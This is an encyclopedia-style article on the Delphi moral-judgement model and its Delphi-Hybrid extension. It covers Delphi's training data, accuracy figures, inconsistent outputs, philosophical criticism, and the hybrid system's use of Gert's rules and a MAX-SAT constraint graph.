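# Delphi-Hybrid: adding symbolic moral rules and consistency checks to the Delphi model

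## Delphi and its inconsistent judgements, 2021 to 2022

Delphi-Hybrid is a computer system that predicts how people would judge everyday actions, such as breaking a promise or speaking loudly in a library. It combines a neural network that learned moral judgements from many examples with a set of written moral rules, and it checks the resulting judgements against each other. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington released the neural network in October 2021 under the name Delphi, and its mistakes soon attracted attention. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added the rules and the consistency check in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence.

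### What Delphi takes in and returns

A user of Delphi types a short text in ordinary English that describes an action ("driving a friend to the airport"), asks about one, or makes a claim ("women cannot be scientists"). For an action or a question, Delphi returns the label good, neutral or bad. Neutral covers matters that people may decide for themselves. For a claim, Delphi predicts whether society at large would agree. In each case it adds a short phrase, such as "it's rude" for an action or "no, women can" for a claim, but gives no further reasons.

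The team intended these outputs as descriptive judgements, that is, as reports of what people think is right or wrong. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive statement, and a survey could confirm it. "Abandoning babies is bad" is a moral claim, and the team did not want Delphi to make any. (Critics doubt that the line holds in practice.)

Delphi's main attraction was that it could adjust its judgements to the circumstances. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. To test this, the team wrote 259 situations by starting from simple actions and adding or changing details. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, reached 72.6% with thirty worked examples in its prompt and 75.4% with three.

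### Norm Bank and the training

Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations. The team built the collection by converting four existing datasets, all labelled by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), into a single question-and-answer format.

Social Chemistry is by far the largest of the four. Its makers took one-sentence situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, and asked crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them. Each rule pairs a judgement with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am". Moral Stories contributes short narratives in which a character can pursue the same intention by a moral or an immoral action. ETHICS contributes brief first-person scenarios, which its makers chose because they were uncontroversial. Social Bias Frames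 contains online posts labelled for offensiveness. The team rewrote each post as the act of saying or posting it, so that Delphi would learn to label prejudiced remarks as bad. A fifth dataset supplied some 28,000 pairs of actions for comparison, a use that the team later treated as secondary.

About 1.45 million of the 1.7 million items come from Social Chemistry, which holds only some 292,000 rules of thumb. Templates produced the rest by presenting the same action as a statement and as a question, with and without its situation. The team also turned rules into their opposites ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") so that Delphi would learn to disagree with them. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the team wrote a list of phrases by hand to go with the crowdworkers' labels. Jiang and colleagues describe the crowdworkers as primarily educated, white and from the United States.

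Delphi was trained in three stages. The first produced T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. In the second, further training on six sets of commonsense questions turned T5-11B into UNICORN. The team chose this existing model because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. For instance, judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. In the third stage, the team trained UNICORN on Norm Bank for about 72 hours to produce Delphi.

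The middle stage made little difference. A version of T5-11B trained directly on Norm Bank scored 93.3% on descriptions of actions, against Delphi's 93.5%. The variety of the examples mattered more. In an experiment with a smaller model, the team compared a training set of only bare actions, such as "speaking", with one that mixed bare actions with fuller descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Training on the mixed set gave a better score, 89.7% against 87.1%, even though the set was seven times smaller.

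### The 92.8% figure

Delphi's predictions matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of Norm Bank items that the model had not seen in training, which is the result people usually quote. GPT-3 reached 60.2% when given no examples.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. The 92.8% is the average of two human ratings, 91.2% for descriptions of actions and 94.3% for yes/no claims. Three crowdworkers judged each of Delphi's phrases for a random sample of items, and a phrase counted as correct if at least two found it plausible. The 60.2% is the average of two automatic scores, 52.3% and 68.1%, which measure how often GPT-3 favoured the right label from a ready-made set. Delphi's automatic scores were higher than its human ratings, at 93.5% and 98.0%, so the mismatch does not exaggerate its lead.

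The result does, however, depend on which model Delphi is compared with. A program that always gave the most common label would have scored 66.1% on the descriptions of actions, well above GPT-3's 52.3%. With thirty examples in its prompt, GPT-3 rose to an average of 82.8% in the human ratings. Jiang and colleagues later added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the comparison, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Both models are now old, and the ranking mainly reflects what was available at the time.

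Delphi's score also depends on how hard the question is. The automatic score for descriptions of actions merges good with neutral, on the grounds that the boundary between them is often unclear. When Delphi had to distinguish all three labels, its accuracy fell to 80.4%. The team also compiled 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from early logs of the demo and from crowdworkers. The raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's phrases on these questions.

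These figures all measure agreement with a particular group of people, so they are not evidence that the judgements are correct. Because the test scores each item separately, a model can score well and still contradict itself often, for example by giving opposite answers to two questions that differ only in wording.

### Why the team worked from examples

Much of the earlier work on machine ethics was top-down, meaning that the designer states a few principles and the machine derives its judgements from them. Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. The Delphi team instead worked bottom-up, from many judgements about particular cases.

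The first was practical. Principles conflict, and machines are poor at deciding which should take priority. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule settles which to follow. The team compared this with the early decades of AI research, when programmers tried to encode intelligence as logical rules and found that the rules couldn't handle the variety of real situations. Learning from examples had been far more successful.

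The second reason was that people have not agreed on the general principles of morality, so researchers who build some into a machine impose their own values on it. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible, and claim only that a bottom-up method leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views.

The team took its philosophical model from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. The procedure was to put a range of moral cases before many people, look for patterns in their judgements, and state these patterns as general principles that also cover new cases. Rawls never carried it out. In the team's version, the crowdworkers behind Norm Bank supply the judgements and the neural network finds the patterns. Rawls's procedure would produce principles that anyone could read and dispute,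 but Delphi's patterns are encoded in the network's 11 billion parameters, where people can't readily inspect them.

By 1971, when *A Theory of Justice* appeared, Rawls wanted more than a method that only collects judgements. Such a method also collects the prejudices that the judges share. In the team's account, Rawls foresaw this danger and therefore held that ethical theory must "work from both ends". Principles should sometimes give way to firm judgements about cases, and widely held judgements should sometimes give way to principles of justice. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Delphi works only from judgements about cases, as the team acknowledged, and critics have questioned whether it should appeal to Rawls at all.

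### The inconsistencies

The team published its first Delphi paper, a preprint, on 14 October 2021, together with a website where anyone could ask the model questions. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), social media users started posting flawed answers from the model almost immediately, and the team then changed the website to make clear that Delphi was strictly a research demonstration.

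The preprint had already mentioned some weaknesses. For example, Delphi labelled running a blender "rude" at both 3 am and 3 pm. In July 2022 the team issued a long revision, which discusses inconsistent predictions under a separate heading. Four of its examples show different kinds of error.

Delphi judged practising drums "okay" at 12:00 pm and 12:15 pm but "rude" at 12:30 pm. Some hours are clearly worse for drumming than others, but nothing about 12:30 pm explains why the judgement should change then. This is the reverse of the blender error, where Delphi missed a difference in time that matters. In both cases, the network seems not to have learned a reliable connection between the digits in a sentence and the time of day.

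Delphi's judgement of an act could change when the act was paraphrased. Delphi judged that torturing a cat "in secret" was "cruel" and that doing it "behind other people" was "bad", but that doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay", though the three descriptions mean much the same thing. The team had tried to make Delphi robust to changes of form by including variants such as "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza" in the training data, but training on changes of tense evidently did not carry over to changes of wording.

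Delphi judged that killing a bear or "a cute bear" was "wrong", but it answered incorrectly for "an ugly bear", although the bear's appearance is irrelevant.

In the last and most notorious example, Delphi labelled "performing genocide" as "wrong" but answered "okay" when the words "if it creates jobs" were added. According to the team, harmless phrases that usually go with good actions can reverse the label of a terrible one. Unlike a bear's looks, jobs are a real moral consideration. Delphi's error was in weighing them, since no number of jobs comes close to justifying genocide.

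These errors also differ in what it takes to detect them. The cat error requires no moral premise, because if the descriptions mean the same and the answers conflict, at least one answer must be wrong. The drums and bear errors require a modest premise about what is irrelevant. The genocide error is harder to detect, because a model that approved of job-creating genocide under every paraphrase would be consistent and still badly wrong. Catching it requires either a principle about killing, or the judgement on genocide by itself together with a reason for letting that judgement prevail. A consistency check alone would therefore not have fixed all of these errors.

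### Delphi+ and the human-rights probe

The 2022 revision addressed these faults with better training data. The team selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the demo. About 13,000 of these concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities such as religion or nationality. Annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it wrong. This produced about 200,000 pairs of queries and answers, and the team trained a new version, Delphi+, on these pairs and Norm Bank. The method remained bottom-up because the judgements still came from crowdworkers, but it had a top-down element because the researchers chose the topics.

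To measure the effect, the team used a test for social bias that it had built from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It turned the Declaration into 38 sentence templates, such as one on the right to equal pay, and inserted 213 social identities (such as "women", "poor people" and "people from North Korea") into each, producing 8,094 sentences. The team assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so it counted any failure to affirm one as bias against the group in question. Some failures may have been misreadings of the sentence instead, which the team could not separate out.

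Delphi failed on 1.30% of the sentences (about 105), and Delphi+ failed on 0.68% (about 55). The accuracy of Delphi+ on Norm Bank stayed practically the same. The error rate fell most for identities of social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people, from 6.07% to 2.02%. Delphi had already made no errors on gender in this test, so the 13,000 queries about gender could not improve the score. The error rate for religion rose slightly, from 0.22% to 0.44%.

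Changing the wording had a larger effect than retraining. When the team replaced "have" with "should have" throughout, as in poor people "should have" the right to own property, the original Delphi's error rate fell to 0.19%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as the present state of the world. This is plausible, since many poor people do not enjoy the rights that the Declaration grants them. The result also means that the amount of bias found depends heavily on how the question is phrased.

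Delphi+ is thus a real but small improvement on the problem it addressed. Additional examples do not solve the separate problem of consistency. They can correct the model's answers to the questions they cover and to similar ones, but they give it no way to compare its answers. When Delphi+ labels torturing a cat "if others don't see it", the label it would give to torturing a cat "in secret" does not affect the result. Training rewards a match with each label separately and imposes no penalty when two answers clash. The new data even contained clashes, because the team deliberately kept annotators' differing answers to the same query. Adding the cat and drums examples to the training set would settle only a few of the endless ways to rephrase a question.

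### When the hybrid appeared

The July 2022 revision discusses a move towards "hybridization" of bottom-up and top-down methods and presents Delphi+ as a first step, which is why Delphi-Hybrid is often mistakenly dated to it. The revision contains no symbolic rules and no procedure for resolving conflicts between judgements. The team described the fuller use of top-down constraints as an open research question and included it in a closing list of seventeen questions for future work, asking how such constraints could help a computer reach reflective equilibrium. In a reply to critics in the same revision, the team conceded that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as philosophical theories of reflective equilibrium require. On the examples of the drums and the cat, it wrote that future efforts would have to try either "external mechanisms" or changes to the model's internal representations.

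Jiang and colleagues present Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid as two separate studies in their journal article, which Nature Machine Intelligence received in December 2023, accepted in December 2024 and published in 2025. Delphi+ uses selected data. Delphi-Hybrid uses symbolic reasoning, and the article introduces it with the example of genocide that creates jobs. In their public code repository, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues also list separate components for Delphi, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid. Delphi-Hybrid takes the external route, one of the two that the team had named in 2022. It collects several judgements about the same event, some from the neural model and some from written rules, and looks for conflicts between them.

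## The critics of Delphi and the authors' replies

### The public demo

Most people encountered Delphi through its website, which had received more than four million queries by July 2022. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that Delphi labelled "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan collected more examples in *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. Delphi's first version labelled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents "okay", and labelled it "wasteful" only at $15 billion.

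Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the team added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes of terms and conditions before asking anything. A notice warned that "model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". The team also updated the software, and by version 1.0.4 some of the worst answers had gone. In a blog post the researchers admitted mistakes and said they had not expected the public to be so determined to expose Delphi's limits. Allen and Karlan thought the team should have expected this, because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours over racist and sexist tweets. They worried more about visitors who were not trying to expose Delphi's flaws, who might miss them and credit it with moral authority.

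### Description or prescription

The most sustained academic criticism came from Talat, Blix and colleagues, who published *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) a month after Delphi's release. They later extended their criticism to the whole task of predicting moral judgements from text in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

They mainly argue that Delphi cannot be the purely descriptive model its makers intended. They grant that a representative collection of judgements could help researchers describe a population's moral views. But Delphi also produces judgements about new cases. A moral judgement ranks possible states of the world as better or worse, so in their view any system that outputs one is prescribing, whatever its makers say.

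The critics cited the team's own wording as evidence that Delphi was not purely descriptive. The first preprint called Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for machines, and the critics pointed out that descriptive models do not need textbooks. Three team members also marked sample outputs as approximately correct, including the advice not to drink coffee when pregnant. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends moderate consumption, so the marking looked like the team's own opinion on a medical question.

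In the July 2022 revision of its preprint, *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), the team replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey. Since 1981 the survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views and published the dominant answers by country or region. The social scientists who run it do not endorse those answers or try to spread them, and the team wrote that people can read Delphi's outputs in the same way. Treating the outputs as binding would require a further argument, which the team does not offer.

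The comparison answers part of the objection. "It's wrong" can be a report if everyone understands it to mean "people like our crowdworkers would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues go too far when they write that providing ethical judgements is normative regardless of context, because people use context to tell whether a speaker is reporting a judgement or making one.

But a survey reports the share of people who chose each answer, the wording of the question, the country and the year, while Delphi gives only one label and a short phrase. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, for example, 59% of Americans thought that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39% thought that it should be illegal in all or most cases. The poll asked about the law rather than morality, but it shows a deep split. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* records that an early version of the Delphi demo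 answered "it's murder" to "aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable". Neither answer shows that Americans are divided, and the change between versions did not reflect a reversal in American opinion.

A neural network could supply some of the missing information. Talat and colleagues assume that Delphi was trained in the usual way, by minimising −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*). Here *s* is a situation, *j* is a person's judgement of it, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. If the training succeeds, the probabilities for a new situation should roughly match a poll of the people who supplied the data. A Delphi that returned "60% wrong, 35% okay" would fit the survey comparison far better, though someone would have to check its probabilities against real polls. Two of Delphi's makers, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, had already worked with Nicholas Lourie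 on predicting how opinion would divide over real-life anecdotes. The 2022 revision lists "distributional moral opinions" among its open questions.

The team says that it does not endorse the prescriptive use of Delphi "for human decision making". In the same paper, however, it used Delphi's scores to steer a story-writing program towards more morally acceptable sentences, which made Delphi's label a standard that the text had to meet. The descriptive reading is reasonable when Delphi is used as a research instrument, but not when another program acts on its labels.

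### Averages and majorities

Talat and colleagues also object to treating a crowd's average opinion as the right answer. They cite a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean guess was very near the true weight. Averaging worked there because an ox has a single weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such answer, so the critics call it a category error to treat the two alike. Majorities can also hold views the critics regard as plainly unethical. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and many Americans once accepted slavery. Opinion on slavery changed because people dissented and argued. A model that turns existing opinion into verdicts gives nobody a way to argue back, which the critics call "populism without democracy".

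The team used almost the same example to make the opposite point. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average comes closer to the truth than most single guesses. Many moral judgements might converge in the same way on objective moral truths, if there are any. If there are none, the pattern common to those judgements is still a first approximation of the morality that people have constructed. The team doesn't take a side on whether objective moral truths exist.

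This reply does not address the cases that worried the critics. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it preserves a prejudice that most of the judges share. Adding more judges only makes the estimate of that prejudice more precise. The team acknowledges this danger elsewhere in the same paper.

The team has the stronger argument about disagreement. Talat and colleagues wrote that conflicting judgements are "simply incommensurable" from a normative point of view, which would mean that praising the training data for its diversity amounts to wanting a moral model that contradicts itself. The team answered that a finished moral theory has to be consistent but its starting material does not. Scientists start from conflicting data and philosophers from conflicting intuitions, and both have ways of working towards a consistent result. That is correct, but the team conceded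 that Delphi had no such procedure, so in 2022 the reply applied to a system that did not yet exist.

The critics also argue that nobody is accountable for Delphi's judgements, which would be a problem even if the model were perfectly accurate. A crowdworker can answer for their own judgement, but not for a new one that Delphi produces by combining many people's. If a company built a model like this into an automated system, the people affected would find its decisions hard to contest, although European Union law gives them a right to challenge some automated decisions. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, protect people without having to model ethics.

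The team replied that humans should decide whether, when and how to apply Delphi's output, and that nobody should use it as a moral authority. The team also said it supports regulation to prevent misuse. These are sensible limits on what the team recommends, but they do not settle who would be responsible for a decision if someone ignored them.

### What the questionnaires found

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır, of the National Research Council Canada, tested Delphi with three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They reasoned that a model that can handle new situations must have picked up some general principles, and they wanted to find out which.

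| Questionnaire | What it measures | Result for Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale (44 questions) | The weight a person gives to the group, to individual rights and to religion or purity | Autonomy highest, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 questions) | The weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
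| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (9 statements) | Whether everyone's welfare counts equally, and whether harm is acceptable for a greater good | Full agreement on equal welfare, none on harm for a greater good |

People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi offers only three labels, so the researchers turned each item in the first questionnaire into ten prompts. Five tested whether Delphi labelled an action right or wrong ("An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong"), and five tested whether it treated a consideration as relevant to morality. Each answer in line with the item earned one point, and a neutral answer earned half a point. In part of the second questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and disagreed with almost every direct negation, so the researchers added milder denials, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history",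 and counted how often Delphi rejected those too.

The prompts revealed contradictions that the team had not listed. Delphi rejected both the claim that following a society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that following them may be wrong, although one of the two must be true. Prompts about whether religious tradition can justify an action scored 3.5 out of 10, while parallel prompts about the scriptures scored 10. The researchers also consider Delphi inconsistent for endorsing loyalty to relatives who have done wrong while agreeing that an action may be right if it opposes the family's beliefs. This example is weaker, since a person can stand by a brother and still reject the family's opinions.

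The researchers then gave Delphi short stories from psychological experiments. Delphi had rejected every questionnaire item that justified harm for a greater good, yet it answered "it's ok" to diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar and rejected the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır concluded that Delphi's answers tend to mirror the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group similar to the people who labelled its data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. None of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics, so the researchers relied on general studies of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. One of their tests also went against the pattern. It used five stories in which people do something disgusting but harmless, such as eating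 the family dog after a car has killed it. People whose ethics centres on autonomy rarely condemn such acts, but Delphi judged all five acts to be wrong.

The 2022 revision cites this study as follow-up work but does not answer it in detail. However, the team has largely conceded the criticism about whose views Delphi represents. The first preprint described its data as diverse judgements gathered "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background", and Talat and colleagues pointed out that it gave no evidence for this. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of the judgements of "US participants" and published the crowdworkers' demographics. Even that label is too broad, because the crowdworkers were mostly white and educated and were not a representative sample of the United States.

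Talat and colleagues had complained that Norm Bank mixes morality with other matters. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, for example, which is unwise rather than immoral. In the 2025 article, Delphi's team replied that it had included both moral norms and social conventions because, according to work in moral psychology, no coherent line separates them. This may justify the contents of Norm Bank, but it does not explain Delphi's answers. Fraser and her co-authors tested Delphi on 16 breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated these 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, yet Delphi labelled 11 of them wrong. Delphi therefore described people's views of these breaches poorly, whichever theory of conventions is right.

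### Two decades of earlier work

In their Carnegie Council article, Allen and Karlan mainly criticized the Delphi team's scholarship. They refer to Delphi's release "last October", so they were writing in late 2021 or 2022 and responding to the first preprint. The preprint had described applying ethical theories to complex real-life situations as "arbitrary and simplistic". It also used the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without mentioning that they came from two decades of research on machine morality. According to Allen and Karlan, the team showed no awareness of that research's arguments that neither approach is enough alone. Allen had a personal stake, having written *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on teaching robots right from wrong, with Wendell Wallach.

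The team corrected much of this in the 2022 revision. In their account of the theory, they no longer call ethical theories arbitrary. They cite Wallach and Allen for the top-down approach and credit them with foreseeing that machine morality would benefit from both top-down and bottom-up methods. The philosopher Regina Rini of York University in Canada also joined as a co-author and guided the revision's use of ethical theory. Talat and colleagues had asked for this kind of collaboration between disciplines.

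The 2022 text named Wallach and Allen when making the case for combining the two methods. The 2025 article replaces their names with a numbered reference and describes the case as "in line with arguments made in the domain of robotics". Both papers credit the idea mainly to Rawls. The team has therefore answered the charge of ignoring the literature, though more by citing it than by discussing its arguments. The team now agrees with Allen and Karlan that a bottom-up model is not enough.

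### Rawls's competent judges

The appeal to Rawls raises another difficulty, because his 1951 procedure relies on the opinions of "competent" judges rather than those of just anyone. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence and an average person's knowledge of the world and of the consequences of common actions. But the judge must also know the particular facts of each case, pass certain tests of reasonableness, and have a sympathetic understanding of the people involved.

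Crowdworkers easily meet the first requirements, which Rawls deliberately set low. Knowing the facts of the case is harder, because many items in Norm Bank are a single line long, and one like "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't describe a particular case. Talat and colleagues add that how a dilemma is presented can change people's answers, citing an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Sympathetic understanding is also doubtful when a fairly uniform group judges the lives of people unlike themselves.

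Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 article that critics have questioned whether the judges in earlier, smaller studies of this kind were competent. They reply that such studies have shown bottom-up methods to be reliable for describing patterns in people's moral judgements, and that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. This is a fair answer for a purely descriptive project, since a survey of public opinion does not need competent respondents. But it weakens the link to Rawls, who thought his procedure could support conclusions about how people ought to act. The team noted in 2022 that such conclusions need further arguments, which it left aside. Without those arguments, Delphi uses Rawls's method of looking for patterns in moral judgements but lacks his reason for trusting the results.

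Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that Rawls's procedure seems objective by design but produced more doctrinaire results than it should have allowed. Better judges would therefore not necessarily have given Delphi a sound basis.

### What a consistency check could fix

Some of these objections describe faults that a program could find by comparing Delphi's answers with each other. The clearest example is the pair of answers about society's traditions, which contradict each other on any moral view. Fraser and her co-authors quote the philosopher Abby Jaques to explain why such contradictions matter more in a machine than in a person: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A consistency check would also supply the step missing from the team's reply on conflicting judgements. But finding a contradiction does not show which answer to drop, so the program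 also needs a way to choose between them.

A consistency check would miss a prejudice that Delphi applied to every case, because catching it takes a principle from outside the data. Someone has to choose that principle, and the team had wanted to avoid making such choices. But Talat and colleagues wanted the norms in such a system to be open to debate, and written principles help with that because people can read them and object.

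Other objections would stand even if Delphi never contradicted itself. Its answers would still come from a narrow group of crowdworkers judging one-line descriptions, a single label would still hide how much people disagree, and it would still be unclear who is responsible for a decision based on it. The written rules would also make it harder for the team to defend Delphi as a description of people's moral views. When a rule overrides the label that most crowdworkers would have chosen, the output no longer reflects what they think, and the comparison with the World Values Survey no longer applies.

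## How Delphi-Hybrid reaches a judgement

Jiang and colleagues explain Delphi-Hybrid with the example "shooting a bear to save your child". Delphi alone would label only this sentence. Delphi-Hybrid also collects Delphi's labels for reworded versions of the sentence and for its parts, adds labels from written rules, and records which labels conflict. It then discards some of the conflicting labels and takes a vote among the rest.

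### Splitting and rewording the event

A parser (a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence) splits the event into a main event and a secondary event. The main event contains the leading verb and is the action being judged, here "shooting a bear". The secondary event is "save your child". The parser finds the boundary using parts of speech and words that often join two events, such as "because", "if", "when" and "by".

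Splitting helps with the 2022 error in which Delphi answered "okay" to genocide "if it creates jobs". A split at "if" produces "performing genocide", which Delphi labels correctly, so the system has a correct label to compare with the wrong one.

The split depends on grammar rather than moral importance. "Defending your child by shooting a bear" describes the same act, but its leading verb is "defending", so the parser would treat the shooting as secondary. This matters little because the later calculation gives both parts the same weight.

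GPT-3 writes the paraphrases, with three worked examples in its prompt. A filter then rejects any paraphrase that differs too much in length or changes who does what to whom. The event and the paraphrase must also imply each other. The team's diagram shows two candidates, "shooting a bear that threatens your child" and "defending your child by shooting a bear", and only the second appears in the final graph.

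Paraphrases can expose an error only if Delphi's answer changes with the wording, as it did in the example about torturing a cat. If Delphi makes the same mistake in every wording, paraphrases make the problem worse because each one adds another label supporting the mistake.

Delphi then labels the event, the paraphrase and the two parts. In the diagram, it labels the full event as negative, although it had labelled the very similar "killing a bear to save a child" as okay.

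It is not entirely clear which version of the neural model supplies these labels. The article calls it Delphi, but in the public code repository, Jiang and colleagues keep the "collective reasoning" part of Delphi-Hybrid in a folder named after Delphi+ and its other components in a folder named after Delphi. They had already switched the public demo to Delphi+ by July 2022. The difference matters because Delphi+ had extra training on queries from the demo.

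### COMET's inferences

The written rules need information beyond the sentence itself. For example, a rule that looked only for the word "kill" would miss "shooting a bear". Delphi-Hybrid therefore uses COMET, a neural model that generates commonsense inferences about an event.

COMET learned from 1.33 million items of commonsense knowledge. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) explains that COMET stores this knowledge in its network parameters and writes its inferences as free text, so it can respond to events outside its training data. For example, it can infer that pouring coffee comes before drinking it.

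COMET takes an event *e* and a type of relation *r*, such as what the person wanted or what happens next, and searches for the inferences *c* with the highest probability *P*(*c* | *e*, *r*). Delphi-Hybrid uses eleven relations and takes five inferences for each, for a total of 55 per event. The diagram shows four inferences for the bear example: the person then "kills a bear", is seen as "brave", first needed "to have a gun", and acted because they wanted "to protect yourself". The first inference can trigger a rule about killing. The last is slightly inaccurate, because the person is protecting a child.

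Delphi-Hybrid next counts morally salient terms, keywords that the team linked to moral principles after studying development examples. The counts form a moral saliency vector, a list of numbers that records which moral categories the terms belong to, how often they occur, and whether they point to something good or bad.

### Gert's principles and the rules

The team took its principles from the American philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. Stratton-Lake (2005), in *Common Morality*, a review of Gert's book of that name, lists ten rules, which forbid:

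1. killing;
2. causing pain;
3. disabling someone;
4. taking away someone's freedom;
5. taking away someone's pleasure;
6. deceiving;
7. breaking a promise;
8. cheating;
9. breaking the law;
10. neglecting one's duty.

Rules 1 to 5 forbid directly causing five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Rules 6 to 10 forbid actions that cause the same harms indirectly. Gert also recognised moral ideals, which encourage but do not require people to prevent these harms.

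A computer can't apply "do not kill" directly, so the team wrote symbolic rules that turn the saliency vector into a label. The article gives one example, a rule that returns neutral if the event implies "protect consciousness" more strongly than "do not kill", on the grounds that saving lives may justify killing. To use invented numbers, if COMET's inferences about the bear contained nine terms linked to protecting life and six linked to killing, the rule would return neutral.

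Gert also allowed justified exceptions, but his test for them is much more demanding. As Stratton-Lake explains, one first answers ten questions to establish the morally relevant facts. One then compares the consequences of everyone knowing that this kind of violation is allowed with those of everyone knowing that it is not. Delphi-Hybrid instead compares keyword counts. These counts may also mislead, because COMET could produce five inferences that express nearly the same idea, which would raise a count without adding evidence.

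The team implemented each principle in more than one way, for example by applying a rule once to the whole event and once to a part of it. In the bear diagram, one rule about killing returns negative and another returns neutral. The diagrams also include rules called "moral valency" and "moral impartiality", which are not among Gert's ten.

More recent work uses a language model to write the logic. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), Gemma-4 31B reads a text, extracts moral dilemmas and expresses the competing duties in each as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. This avoids keyword lists, but the formulas depend on how the model interprets each case. Delphi-Hybrid's rules are cruder, but people can read and dispute them before the system judges anything.

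### The moral constraint graph

Delphi-Hybrid records all these labels in a moral constraint graph, in which each label is a node. The bear diagram has nine nodes:

| Node | Source | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a bear to save your child | Delphi, full event | Negative | 3 |
| Defending your child by shooting a bear | Delphi, paraphrase | Neutral | 3 |
| Shooting a bear | Delphi, main event | Negative | 1 |
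| Save your child | Delphi, secondary event | Positive | 1 |
| Moral valency | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Killing, first version | Rule | Negative | 1 |
| Killing, second version | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Law abiding | Rule | Neutral | 1 |
| Pain | Rule | Neutral | 1 |

Each node has the value −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive) and belongs to a moral concept. A rule's concept is the principle behind it, and the concept for Delphi's predictions is the crowdsourced morality that the team associates with Rawls.

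An edge joins two nodes only when their labels violate a logical constraint. An identity constraint applies to nodes that represent the same moral concept, such as the two versions of the rule about killing. An entailment constraint applies when one judgement implies another about a different concept. A contradiction constraint applies when two judgements are fundamentally in tension, and the diagram uses it for Delphi predictions that conflict with other nodes.

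The final judgement in the diagram is neutral, although Delphi alone labels the event negative. Counting the labels on the nine nodes gives the same result, with five neutral, three negative and one positive.

### Deciding which labels to keep

Before it counts votes, Delphi-Hybrid decides which nodes to keep. It treats this as a MAX-SAT problem, in which a program tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible when they cannot all hold together. Each node *i* has a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the system keeps the node and 0 if it drops it. Each edge has a variable *x*ᵢⱼ, which is also 0 or 1. The system looks for the selection with the highest score:

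maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, where *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

The first sum runs over the nodes and adds the weight *w*ᵢ of each node the system keeps. The weight is 3 for Delphi's label on the event or a paraphrase, and 1 for its label on a part or for a rule. The second sum runs over the edges and rewards the system for resolving conflicts. If the system keeps both nodes of a conflicting pair, the limit on *x*ᵢⱼ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the pair adds nothing. If it drops at least one of them, *x*ᵢⱼ can be 1 and the pair adds a point.

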